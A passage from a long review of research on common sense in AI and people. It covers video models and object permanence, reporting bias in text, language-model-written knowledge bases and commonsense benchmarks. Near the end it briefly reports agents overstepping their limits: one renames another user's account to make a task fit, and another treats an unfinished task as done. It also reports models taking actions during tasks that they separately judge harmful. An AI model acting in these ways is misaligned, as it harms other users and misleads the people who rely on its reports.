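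Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. Their results support this for object permanence, at least as IntPhys measures it, because V-JEPA learned it without a built-in representation of objects. The evidence is weaker for solidity and collisions, about which the model learned little. V-JEPA also has some built-in structure, since its designers chose what the model hides, what it predicts and what counts as an error. These choices are general, though, and changing them reduced accuracy less than one might expect. Hiding random blocks instead of large areas lowered accuracy on IntPhys by only about five points.

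### A harder test and children's head cameras

IntPhys 2, a newer benchmark from 2025, has more realistic scenes, with moving shadows, natural obstructions and sometimes a moving camera. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether a model learns better from a child's own view of the world than from web videos. They trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of six and 32 months. They compared this model with three others and with the human score reported in the IntPhys 2 paper.

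| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2, a larger successor | Mostly web video, over 1.7 million hours | 52% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | SAYCam, 472 hours | 53% |
| V-JEPA from Garrido and colleagues | Instructional videos, 128 hours | 54% |
| People | | 96% |

The model in the fourth row is the same one that scored over 70% on every property of the original IntPhys, so either its knowledge of objects didn't transfer to more complicated scenes or the first test had measured something simpler than knowledge of objects. The second row shows that more data isn't enough either, since V-JEPA 2 had nearly 3,700 times as much video as the model trained on SAYCam.

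The result is weak evidence on whether children's video is better or worse for training, because all four models scored so close to chance that the test could hardly have detected an effect of their training data. Su and colleagues also found that a model's surprise rose and fell in much the same way in the possible and impossible versions of a scene, so an average over the whole video was very sensitive to noise. They point out that SAYCam holds far less than a child sees, and that it lacks information about the child's own movements, which may be important for learning physics. The recordings also start at six months, and infants in the rotating-screen experiment looked longer at the impossible event before that age.

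### The Zero-shot World Model

The children's video that Aw and colleagues used comes from BabyView, a larger collection recorded when the children were between about five months and five years old. In their test of what happens when a hand moves an object, the standard V-JEPA 2, trained on web video, matched the near-perfect scores of their network, the Zero-shot World Model. When they trained V-JEPA 2 on BabyView instead, it fell well short, while their network's scores barely dropped. Since the data were the same, the difference must come from how the two systems learn and how researchers get answers out of them.

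The main difference in learning is which parts of the video are hidden. The Zero-shot World Model is given one complete frame, which shows what everything looks like, so it needs the few visible patches of the next frame only to learn how things have moved. Revealing those patches removes about 90% of the error in predicting the rest of the frame.

Aw and colleagues also trained versions that hid equal shares of both frames, either 45% or 90%. These did substantially worse. Hiding 45% of each frame gives the network the same total information as the uneven rule, but what it learns about movement is spread over many patches, and no small group of them controls the prediction. This is a problem because the researchers query the network by changing a few patches and comparing the predictions before and after. With the uneven rule, moving one patch of a cup makes the network predict that the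 whole cup moves, while with the even rule, changing one patch has less effect and other influences obscure it.

The short programs used to query the network in these ways, which Aw and colleagues call readouts, build on one another. One finds how each point moves between two frames. Another applies that program to a left-eye and a right-eye image to estimate depth, and the one that picks out objects uses it to find which pixels move along with a shifted patch. People wrote all of these programs to use what the network has learned.

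To find out how much the readouts contribute, Aw and colleagues tested both hiding rules with two ways of getting answers from the network, their own readouts and a simple method that matches similar features. The uneven rule with their own readouts performed best on every task, and changing either part lowered performance on every task. With the simpler method, the network was only about as good as other leading systems that train without labels. A network can therefore hold useful knowledge about movement that a poor readout doesn't extract. This bears on Brachman and Levesque's second question, how a machine would learn to use the knowledge it has, because in this system people supplied the method and the machine did not learn it.

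The physics test is also easier than the near-perfect scores suggest. It shows the network where the hand ends up and counts a prediction as correct if that prediction is closer to the true second frame than the unchanged first frame is. The test leaves out object permanence.

The evidence that limited data can be enough is stronger. When Aw and colleagues trained the model on a single child's recordings, one pass through the 128 hours worked about as well as 2,000. The single pass presented the recordings in order of the child's age, shuffled only within periods of up to a day, which is much closer to how a child gets its experience.

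Aw and colleagues hold a view called architectural nativism, in which the machinery is innate and the content is learned. The readouts count as machinery, and they suggest that evolution could have wired similar ones into the brain. They add that search and learning could find such structure, which would make it consistent with Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" against building in human knowledge. Search and learning may be able to find it, but they didn't show this, because people designed the readouts.

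### What video models keep of a hidden object

A video model that plans or predicts has to keep track of objects that have gone out of view. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tests this ability more directly than a score for a whole video can. The first test used filmed magic tricks in which an object leaves a closed hand. V-JEPA 2's surprise followed the amount of motion in the film and never the moments that people had rated as surprising. The model may have had no expectation about the object, or surprise may have been the wrong way to look for one.

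Xie and Alanwar therefore examined V-JEPA 2's predictions directly. They rendered a ball moving across a textured background, and at a certain moment they removed the strip along its path from the model's input. The model had to predict the missing strip from the rest of the video. They compared this prediction with the encoder's representations of two complete videos, one in which the ball carried on and one in which it vanished. If the prediction was closer to the first, they counted the model as having kept the ball in its prediction. Each result covers 60 scenes.

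The version of V-JEPA 2 that scored highest on IntPhys predicted the moving ball in 92% of scenes just after it disappeared from view, but in none a quarter of a second later. A bigger version did little better. When the ball had stopped before the strip disappeared, the predictions contained it in 41% of scenes on average, though copying the last view would have scored 97% or more. When 90% of the surroundings were also hidden, as in the model's original training, one version kept the moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds, but the other two still lost it at once. A faint trace of the ball remained in the predictions throughout, but it was too weak to change the result of the comparison.

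The encoder had the information that the predictor left out. Using a simple classifier on the encoder's output, Xie and Alanwar could tell perfectly whether the ball was present. After an opaque box closed over the ball and moved off, they could still tell what was inside from the box's representation, with at least 91% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. The same classifier found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs half a second after the box closed, and in none after that. So a single system can encode a very simple fact and still not use it in its predictions. The result doesn't show that the encoder has a lasting memory, because it processes the whole clip at once, including the part in which the ball was visible.

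The cause may be the way V-JEPA trains. It hides the same area in every frame, so a model can often fill the gap from the visible areas around it at that instant, without remembering anything. When Xie and Alanwar let the ball reappear at the end of the clip, the only prediction that changed was the one for the moment just before. They note that this fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Other designs had similar trouble. A model that predicts pixels kept almost nothing, and NVIDIA's Cosmos, which predicts a video piece by piece as a language model predicts text, kept a ball in a stationary box but lost one in a moving box.

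After 16,000 more training steps on ordinary video with V-JEPA's usual masks, a version of the model that had lost track of a hidden moving ball almost at once kept track of it for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but it did not keep track of a stationary ball. When the training also hid areas for only part of the clip, the model kept track of a stationary ball to the end and tended to predict that a moving ball had stopped where it was last visible. Experience can therefore teach a general video model some object permanence, but the learning rule partly determines whether the model predicts that a hidden ball keeps rolling or stops.

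### Teaching object permanence after pretraining

Xie and Alanwar also tried teaching it directly. They left the finished V-JEPA 2's encoder unchanged and trained only its predictor, for 3,000 steps, on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. Before this training, the model predicted a ball in the opened box in at most 17% of scenes. Afterwards it did so in every scene, with boxes closed for up to 2.9 seconds. It almost never predicted a ball when the box had been empty from the start, or when the ball had left the scene as the box closed.

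This is teaching after the fact, and it needed very little training because the encoder already had the information. But the same program generated the practice and test scenes. The score was still between 85% and 97% when Xie and Alanwar put natural video behind the boxes, but this is the only evidence that the learning transfers, and it shows only limited transfer. What the model learned was also rigid. In the test with the hidden strip, the model mostly still predicted the ball in the earlier frames even when the final frames showed that it had gone. Wood's chicks kept searching behind the original screen in much the same way, despite thousands of events that should have taught them otherwise.

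Real hands were harder because the encoder lost most of the information about a coin when a hand closed over it. Training the predictor alone could not fix this. The predictor learned a shortcut, predicting a coin in any hand that had held one, even if someone had taken the coin away before the hand closed. Training the encoder as well, with examples of coins that had been taken away, removed the shortcut. The new model was right on nearly all of the held-out clips, but there were only 12, four of them from two people whose videos it had never seen.

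Xie and Alanwar conclude that, for these models, scores on the original IntPhys do not track what the model retains about a hidden object. Training with boxes raised V-JEPA 2's score from 84% to 93%, but training without the hidden boxes raised it to 94%, as did training on scenes in which nothing moved. Even training on scenes in which objects jumped to a random place in every frame raised it to 89%. Training on real hands, which did teach the model to keep track of a coin, lowered the score to about 30%, well below chance. Xie and Alanwar scored the benchmark differently from Garrido and colleagues, and could not reproduce the published numbers with Garrido and colleagues' method. Still, a score of 98% on IntPhys is now weaker evidence of object permanence than it looked in early 2025.

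*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes WROP (World Reasoning with Object Permanence), the largest attempt to teach object permanence to a pretrained model. The researchers wrote 150 programs, each of which renders variations on one scene, such as three coloured balls that roll into a tunnel and come out in the same lanes. Each program made 10,000 five-second clips, for a total of 1.5 million. The crucial event always happens in the second half of the clip. The researchers fine-tuned Cosmos3-Nano, a video model from NVIDIA with 16 billion weights, to generate the second half from the first half and a short description.

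They then gave 300 questions, two from each program, to this model and 13 others, including commercial ones. Twenty people compared the results in pairs without knowing which model had made them, and the researchers converted their choices into chess-style ratings. The fine-tuned model came third with 1,680 points, behind two models tied at 1,724. The best of the other models that continue a clip from its last frame scored 1,457, so people should prefer the fine-tuned model to it about 78% of the time. In one example, three cups stood on a turntable with a ball under the front one. The fine-tuned model's video showed the table turning and the correct cup, now at the back, being lifted. A commercial model's video showed the cup at the front being lifted, with the ball under it.

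Zhang and colleagues attribute a substantial improvement to the fine-tuning, but the comparison doesn't measure one because the original Cosmos3-Nano was not among the 14 models. A larger relative, Cosmos3 Super, came 11th, but its score is no substitute because it repaints the clip it is given instead of continuing it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in architecture and that training alone can't account for the gap. The ratings also combine object permanence with natural motion and with how well a clip fits its description.

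The test doesn't show transfer beyond rendered scenes either, because no question used real footage. All the questions came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the fine-tuned model had trained on thousands of versions of every scene, while the other 13 models had trained on none. Its rankings hint at limits even within the test. It ranked between first and third on the three kinds of scene about hidden objects but only eighth on collisions, although each model had at most about 14 comparisons for each kind.

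### What people supplied

None of these systems started with a list of objects or an explicit rule that hidden things persist. Each still depended on human choices, which became more specific as the tasks became harder.

| System | What it did well | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Told possible from impossible videos in simple, matched pairs | The rule for hiding parts of a clip, prediction of representations, and a surprise score |
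| Zero-shot World Model | Judged motion, depth and object outlines after training on one child's video | Uneven hiding of two frames, and programs that turn predictions into answers |
| V-JEPA 2 with box training | Predicted that a ball would still be in a closed box | Scenes in which the ball always stays in the box |
| WROP's fine-tuned model | Continued scenes with hidden objects convincingly | A pretrained video model and 150 kinds of scene with the right outcome |

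In the first two systems, people supplied mostly general methods, though the readout for objects comes close to being a fact about the world. In the last two they also supplied facts, but put them in the training data rather than the network. This is especially clear in the WROP scenes, where a person worked out every path in advance instead of using a physics engine. A ball comes out of the tunnel because the scene's author knew that it should. The model learns from what it sees, as in learning from experience, but a teacher chose each clip to illustrate a rule.

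## General knowledge that language models learn from text

Gunning's other route to common sense was the research librarian, a machine that learns by reading. Many researchers expected this approach to fail however much the machine read, because people seldom write down what everyone knows. Lenat had observed this about Cyc's entries, and Gordon and Van Durme measured it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013).

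### Murder, breathing and plane crashes

Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme call the gap between what happens and what people write about "reporting bias". They used counts from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006, in which "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. "Was late" appeared 369,000 times and "was on time" only 24,000. From other texts, a program that turns sentences into general claims produced the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times.

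Official statistics on accidents make it possible to measure the size of the distortion. The last column is the third divided by the second. This ratio is only a rough guide because the web text covers more than one year and one country.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions of such crashes in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
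| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

There were about 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash, but a machine that estimated frequency by counting mentions in text would find plane crashes twice as common as motorcycle crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias with a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. People don't usually describe a man as having two legs, or say that they paid for a book and then owned it. They also prefer to talk about what interests them. Hand-built collections can have the same bias. Gordon and Van Durme quote Lenat's story that Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its database from that time was.

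They also suggest that some knowledge is never stated because people are born with it or learn it before they can talk. Their examples include the facts that solid objects tend to persist and that nobody can grab something out of reach. These are close to core knowledge, so on this view the facts infants learn earliest would be the hardest to get from reading.

Text can imply a fact without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" is odd unless dropped glasses usually break, and "the tree had no branches" is worth writing only because most trees have them. Gordon and Van Durme proposed searching for such constructions one type at a time. Training a language model has a similar effect without anyone listing the constructions. To give a high probability to "break" after "I dropped the glass, but it didn't", the network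 has to connect dropping glasses with breaking them, and training favors any connection that lowers the loss.

Even simple counts of how often common word pairs appear on the web have a correlation of 0.6 with people's judgements of plausibility, according to earlier research cited in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026).

### What happened as the models grew

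In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". Small language models reproduced this kind of error, and some researchers expected larger ones to do worse because they fit the text more closely. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested this in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), using 521 everyday objects whose usual colours people had already rated. They gave each model a sentence such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of 11 colour words.

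The most telling results are for the 198 objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, because people have little reason to mention that colour. Choosing the colour that appears most often next to the object's name in books gives the right answer for 44% of them. Small models from before 2020 did no better. Four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, each given five worked examples, scored 20%, 32%, 54% and 82%, from smallest to largest. Three sizes of Google's PaLM scored 53%, 73% and 81%, in the same order.

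The kind of errors also changed with model size. Larger versions of GPT-3 agreed more with the word counts up to a point, but the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models agreed less with the counts and more with people. Liu and colleagues conclude that very large models can overcome this basic form of reporting bias from text alone. They concede that large models may instead remember longer passages that state the usual colour. Both explanations account for the right colour, but only the first would be evidence that models learn what nobody states.

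*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes that language models overcome reporting bias to some extent but still reflect the biases of their training text, and that these biases make likely events hard to tell from unlikely ones. It adds that people have a similar problem. For example, blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals match the incomplete information in what sighted people say.

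General knowledge is harder to learn from captions than from books. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from images paired with text. Someone captioning a photo of a cat and a dog rarely mentions which is on the left, and almost never mentions that there are no parrots. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, really describe where things are in relation to each other. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

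One study compared 32 versions of one model design that differed in size and amount of training. More training helped with counting, though far too slowly to reach human accuracy, and barely helped with negation. It didn't help at all with spatial relations or with before and after. Asked to pick the one true caption of the form "a photo of a dog that is not brown" out of four, these models did worse than chance because they tended to ignore "not".

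This result probably differs from the banana result because a book gives clues about what it leaves unsaid, while a caption is a few words long and nothing follows it. Commercial models did much better, perhaps because of better data. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 98.5% on spatial relations, but the best score on negation was 65%, by OpenAI's o1. All of these models date from 2024, so the study doesn't show what current models can do.

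People state obvious information more often when asked for it. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photos under different instructions. With the instructions from a standard collection, 2% of captions contained a real negation and 2% included anything about before or after. When the researchers explicitly asked for these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Asking only for counts and positions didn't bring out the rest, so someone has to know what is missing before asking for it. Cyc faced the same difficulty, but it is milder now because a short instruction can produce thousands of examples.

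### A language model writes the entries

A model that has learned unstated knowledge should be able to write it down. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write entries like those in ATOMIC, the collection of if-then statements about social life, and compared them with entries written by people. The entries covered seven kinds of statement about causes, such as what a person needed beforehand or what might prevent an event.

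1. They gave GPT-3 ten human-written events at a time and had it continue the list, which produced 165,000 new events. The human collection had 6,200.
2. For each event and each kind of statement, GPT-3 saw ten worked examples and wrote ten endings. After removing duplicates and fragments, they had 6.5 million entries.
3. People judged 10,000 of these entries, and the researchers trained a smaller network, the critic, to predict the judgements.
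4. They discarded the entries that the critic rated lowest.

In symbols, the filtered collection samples from

P(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x | prompt) · A(x)

where A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts entry x and 0 if it doesn't. The critic adds no knowledge of its own to the list. It only removes entries, such as the one in which a man who cannot find his shirt is therefore wearing a shirt.

Online workers then rated samples from each collection. West and colleagues also fine-tuned the same small model, GPT-2 XL, on each collection and had workers rate the endings it wrote for new events.

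| Training collection | Entries | Entries accepted | Fine-tuned model's endings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3, moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

So by 2021 a language model with a filter could write more and better entries of this kind than paid workers, at an estimated cost of a tenth of a cent each instead of six cents. The strict filter discarded more than half of the acceptable entries, keeping about 2.4 million of about 5.1 million. The small model trained on the entries that remained still beat GPT-3, whose endings the workers accepted 73.3% of the time.

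People wrote less in this project, but their entries served as the examples in every prompt, and their judgements trained the critic. The ratings also measure only whether a statement is plausible. When *CAR* (2023) trained models on the two collections and tested them on commonsense questions, GPT-3's entries alone did no better than the human-written ones, even after strict filtering. The paper concluded that the amount of knowledge did not determine performance.

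Newer projects extract far more. GPTKB 1.5 started with one subject, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for facts about it, and then kept asking about each new name in the answers. It collected 100 million statements for a little over 14,000 dollars, or about a seventieth of a cent each, compared with nearly seven dollars for an assertion in Cyc. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) estimates the accuracy of GPTKB 1.5 at about 75%, higher than earlier collections that programs extracted from text but well below those that people maintain. The next version has 38.4 million statements. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, checked 200 of them by hand and found 94.5% true and 2% false.

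However, these are mainly encyclopedias. In the older base, people are the largest class of entries, followed by films and companies, and a sample of entries fell overwhelmingly under the humanities and the arts. Starting from names leads to the sort of facts that people write down. To find out whether a model knows something people rarely write down, such as that half a table isn't a table, someone still has to think of the question.

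### Why the Winograd schemas stopped working

Levesque had earlier proposed a test that he hoped no system could pass by reading alone. A Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that refers to something different when one word changes. In the best-known example, the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. "It" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show which one is meant, and the two versions share nearly all their words, so the designers expected simple word statistics to be useless.

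A language model needs no special method to take the test. It replaces the pronoun with each noun in turn and compares the probability of the two sentences. Leora Morgenstern, who helped design the challenge, told Communications of the ACM that the statistics needed to resolve the pronouns turned out to be in the huge collections of text. She granted that these statistics reflect "some part of the commonsense knowledge that exists", but said the systems that passed clearly lacked common sense.

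Her two statements are compatible if we distinguish having knowledge from using it. The schemas test whether a system knows how trophies fit into suitcases, and by that standard the models that passed had learned something. But each question supplies the situation and two candidate answers, so the system never has to notice a problem on its own. A model that answers every schema correctly might still fail to use what it knows when packing a suitcase.

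By 2026, models also scored close to perfect on benchmarks about general concepts, such as which of two actions would achieve a goal, according to *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026). Some of the answer keys were unreliable. In audits of commonsense benchmarks described in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025), new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. A two-point difference between models means little when their scores are nearly perfect and the answer key is partly wrong.

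### Scoring models by agreement with people

Nguyen and colleagues dropped the answer key. They took 4,407 statements that 2,046 people had rated, each person rating 50, and gave the same task to 35 models. For every statement there were two questions: do you agree, and do you think most other people would agree? Consensus is how often a respondent's own answer matches the majority's. Awareness is how often the respondent predicts the majority correctly. The final score combines them:

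score = √(consensus × awareness)

A model that shares the majority's view 70% of the time and predicts it 90% of the time scores √0.63, or 79%.

The average model scored 72%, and 25 of the 35 scored below the median person. The best, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and did better than 64.5% of the people, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did better than only about a third. Within a family of models, a model ten times larger scored about 8.6 points higher. The scores were not reliably related to users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons of models.

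The result is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seems. One of the statements is "Eighty percent of success is showing up." Twelve of 21 people agreed with it, so a respondent who disagreed lost a point for consensus. Claude 3 Opus disagreed, though it correctly predicted that most people would agree. Anyone who takes an aphorism literally will lose points in this way. A statement that splits people 12 to 9 is also not something nearly everyone knows. The study does show that people disagree about what is obvious, so human performance is a range and a single figure for it can mislead. Most of the 35 models tested were old by the time the study appeared, although one was a version of GPT-5.

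### Explaining why, and reading between the lines

The CommonWhy test again uses questions that have right answers, but the system has to give an explanation. For example, it has to explain why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. Any one of three answers is correct: she is not a South Korean citizen, she was born in 2003 and he took office in 1979, or he did not win a public election. The system needs facts about both people and has to identify which ones would rule out a vote.

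Toroghi and colleagues built 15,000 such questions from general rules. They took rules from older tests, had GPT-5.1 write more in the same style, and kept only those that two people accepted. A program then filled in real people, places and events from Wikidata, a public database. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched one on the list.

| Model | Well-known subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
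| OpenAI o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% |

Both columns come from the same rules, so the gap between them measures how much obscurity adds to the difficulty. The gap is only one to four points, so most of the errors have another cause. The models might lack facts even about the better-known subjects, reason poorly, or give correct explanations that the list didn't include. All five models came out before 2026, and the best current models would probably score higher.

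GPT-5.1's score is the most interesting because GPT-5.1 had written many of the rules. It could state rules as obvious as that a person who was not yet born cannot have voted, but it missed about four in ten questions built on such rules. People had removed its bad rules, and some of its misses will have come from facts it lacked. Even so, being able to write a rule on request did not guarantee that it could apply the rule to a particular person.

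A system that translated each question into a formal query to the database did far worse, at about 20%. The database contained all the facts it needed, but the query language can't express questions about which fact would explain something.

None of these tests shows whether a system uses its knowledge without being asked. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, comes closer, with sentences like the Turkish equivalent of "The bodyguard of the fashion model who ran away from reporters was very strong." Grammatically, either person could have run away. World knowledge makes the fashion model the likelier reading, since celebrities run from reporters more than bodyguards do, but nothing in the sentence draws attention to this.

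In an online experiment, 86 Turkish speakers read 40 such sentences and quickly answered who had done the thing in question. Their answers shifted strongly towards the more plausible person. For the language models, Karakaş compared the average log-probability per token of two continuations, one for each reading:

Δ = s(bodyguard) − s(fashion model)

A positive Δ means the language model prefers the reading in which the bodyguard ran. Across three models, plausibility affected this preference only weakly, inconsistently or in the wrong direction.

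The largest of the three models was an open one with 30 billion weights, so the result doesn't carry over to the leading systems. The test also differed for people, who answered a question while the models did not. The method is still valuable because it checks whether knowledge affects an interpretation that the system has to make anyway. A test that asked "who is more likely to run away from reporters?" might well have found nothing wrong.

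### The case that common sense is still missing

The best-known sceptics are Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, whose 2015 survey listed the obstacles to automating common sense. In January 2025 they argued in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later* that most of the problem remained. They reviewed three popular approaches and found none satisfactory.

Physical simulation, of the kind in video games, works well only when the task is prediction, the physics is accurate, the positions of things are known precisely, and precise predictions are useful. Hardly any of these conditions hold at the stuck traffic light. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora produced clips that look right at a glance but prove wrong on inspection, for instance when someone tears a sheet of paper in half. They also thought the idea that common sense would emerge on its own in large language models had failed, because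 each new model still made elementary mistakes. In Davis's tests, a 2024 OpenAI model answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth, and confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. They wrote that developers could fix any one mistake, but that new ones kept appearing.

Their evidence about agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, is more relevant to how models are used. They cite TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace with 175 tasks, in which the best system, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, completed 24%. One agent was told to write its answers to a ".docx" file but saved them as plain text. Another was told by a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, but treated the task as finished without contacting that person. A third could not find the right person on the chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's.

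The same models could surely have explained what ".docx" means, or why renaming Bob does not turn him into Alice. Like the driver who knows that lights break and waits anyway, these agents did not use what they knew. The examples therefore support Brachman and Levesque's distinction more strongly than they support the claim that the knowledge is absent.

Forecasts based on this argument have done badly. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a February 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reviews his earlier lists of failures. In 2020 Marcus published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong and called for investment in different approaches. Two years later GPT-3 could solve most of them, and he wrote a new list of 15. Marcus and Davis themselves say recent models no longer make the mistakes they had found in GPT-3. They also predicted that agents would not work well without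 major progress in common sense, which might require "wholesale revisions" in how researchers approach AI. By late 2026 the leading agents, still built around large neural networks that learn mainly from text, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The agents' progress may itself be major progress in common sense, as defenders of Marcus and Davis can argue, but it didn't take the direct work on entities, space and time that Marcus and Davis thought necessary. Their complaint about reliability remains. A list of odd mistakes cannot settle it, because a determined critic can always find another mistake and a developer can always fix it. The failure rate on tasks chosen in advance is better evidence, especially if the knowledge the tasks require is not spelled out.

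### Judging an action harmful and taking it anyway

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, reported more direct evidence that models can fail to use knowledge they have. A model often judged an action harmful when the Institute asked about it separately, yet took that action during a task.

Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the model could make the relevant judgement when someone asked for it. But the separate question helps the model a good deal by picking out one action and raising the subject of harm, much as the questioner selected what to consider in Cyc's *Romeo and Juliet* demonstration. A model in the middle of a task has a goal to pursue and many other details in its input, and it may get no such prompt.

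The finding has at least two possible explanations. The model may never have made the judgement during the task, which would be a failure of the control machinery that Brachman and Levesque describe. Or it may have made the judgement but given it less weight than finishing the task, which would be a problem of priorities. Waymo's "and/or" left similar doubt about why its cars drove into closed lanes. The two explanations call for different remedies, since a reminder of the harm would do little if the model had already taken the harm into account. The judgements also came from separate questions, so the comparison can't show that the model would have condemned the action in exactly the cases where it went ahead.

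## Training studies that try to teach people common sense

People often know better than they act, and many self-help books promise to help. Brachman and Levesque remarked, without naming any, that some of these books seem to imply that common sense can be taught. Such books mostly combine rules of thumb, prompts to stop and think, and stories of people who handled a situation well or badly. Their readers are adults, so a book that worked would be a clear case of teaching common sense after the fact.

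Most trials of self-help reading, however, have tested it as a treatment for depression or anxiety. In 1997 the Dutch psychologist Pim Cuijpers pooled six trials for depression and found a large average effect of 0.82, meaning that the difference between the two groups' averages was 0.82 times the typical spread of individual scores. The average reader ended up with milder symptoms of depression than about 79% of the people on a waiting list. Readers who feel better may also make better decisions, but the trials didn't measure that.

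*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes an online exercise in which people answer three questions that tempt most of them into a mistake, read the right answers with explanations, and write a summary of what they have learned. They then do better on a test of similarly misleading questions. But they take the test straight after the exercise and are told to think carefully, so it doesn't show how they would do a month later without a reminder.

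### Practical intelligence

The psychologist Robert Sternberg has done the best-known work on common sense as something adults have in different amounts. Brachman and Levesque note that he equates common sense with practical intelligence, which he distinguishes from analytical and creative intelligence. In his account, practical intelligence depends largely on tacit knowledge, the know-how people need to reach their goals and usually pick up without anyone teaching it, such as when to bring a manager bad news. His tests describe a situation at work and ask people to rate several possible responses. People score higher the closer their ratings are to those of successful people in the field.

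Sternberg's group and Howard Gardner's group tried to teach this sort of knowledge to fifth and sixth graders, aged about 10 to 12, in a programme called Practical Intelligence for School. Gardner is known for his theory of multiple intelligences. The lessons stated what successful pupils tend to work out for themselves: why schoolwork matters, what their own strengths are, how kinds of task differ, how to plan their work, and why to go back over it. In a two-year evaluation in Connecticut and Massachusetts, the programme improved reading, writing, homework and test-taking.

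This suggests that a teacher can put some tacit knowledge into words and that pupils benefit. But the learners were children and were tested on the same school tasks that the lessons covered, so the results provide little evidence about whether an adult would handle an unfamiliar problem more sensibly.

Critics doubt that practical intelligence is a separate ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the tests share general intelligence, or *g*. Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory*, argued that Sternberg's main claims look plausible only if one ignores a good deal of contrary evidence, and accused his group of reporting results selectively. Riot IQ, a company that offers an IQ test, lists studies in which Sternberg's own data showed a general factor and no distinct practical one. It also argues that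 the theory contradicts itself by requiring practical intelligence to be both specific to a context and applicable across contexts. On Sternberg's side, Grigorenko and colleagues accept in *Academic and practical intelligence* that conventional tests predict performance in many situations, but argue that someone who applies a mental process well in one context may apply it badly in another.

The critics make the stronger case that tacit knowledge doesn't reflect an ability separate from general intelligence. But it could still be teachable, even if the people with the most general intelligence learn it fastest.

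### Teaching a statistical rule

The French mathematician Laplace described probability theory as common sense reduced to calculation. If he was right, lessons in statistics should improve everyday judgement. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) tested this by teaching people the law of large numbers, which holds that a large random sample is usually a better guide to a population than a small one.

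One of their problems concerns Keith, who stops at a petrol station in Nevada with two slot machines. An old man who has played them for years tells him the left one gives about an even chance and the right one is rigged against the player. Keith plays each for a couple of minutes, loses on the left, wins on the right, and decides the old man is wrong. A good answer is that the old man has seen years of plays and Keith only a handful.

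The 347 participants were adults and secondary-school pupils. Fong and colleagues taught some of them the rule in the abstract, with a four-page text and an urn of gumballs, 70% of them blue. For a share p and a sample of n gumballs, the typical gap between the sample and the urn is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

which here is 46 percentage points for one gumball, 23 for four and 9 for 25. The experimenter drew samples of these three sizes to show the gap shrinking. Other participants read three everyday problems, each followed by an explanation of how the law applied. A third group had both kinds of lesson, which took about 25 minutes. Everyone then wrote answers to 15 problems for which the law was useful and three for which it was not.

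| Group | Answers that used a statistical idea | Answers that used one well |
|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 42% | 23% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 25% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 35% |
| Rule | 56% | 37% |
| Rule and worked examples | 64% | 46% |

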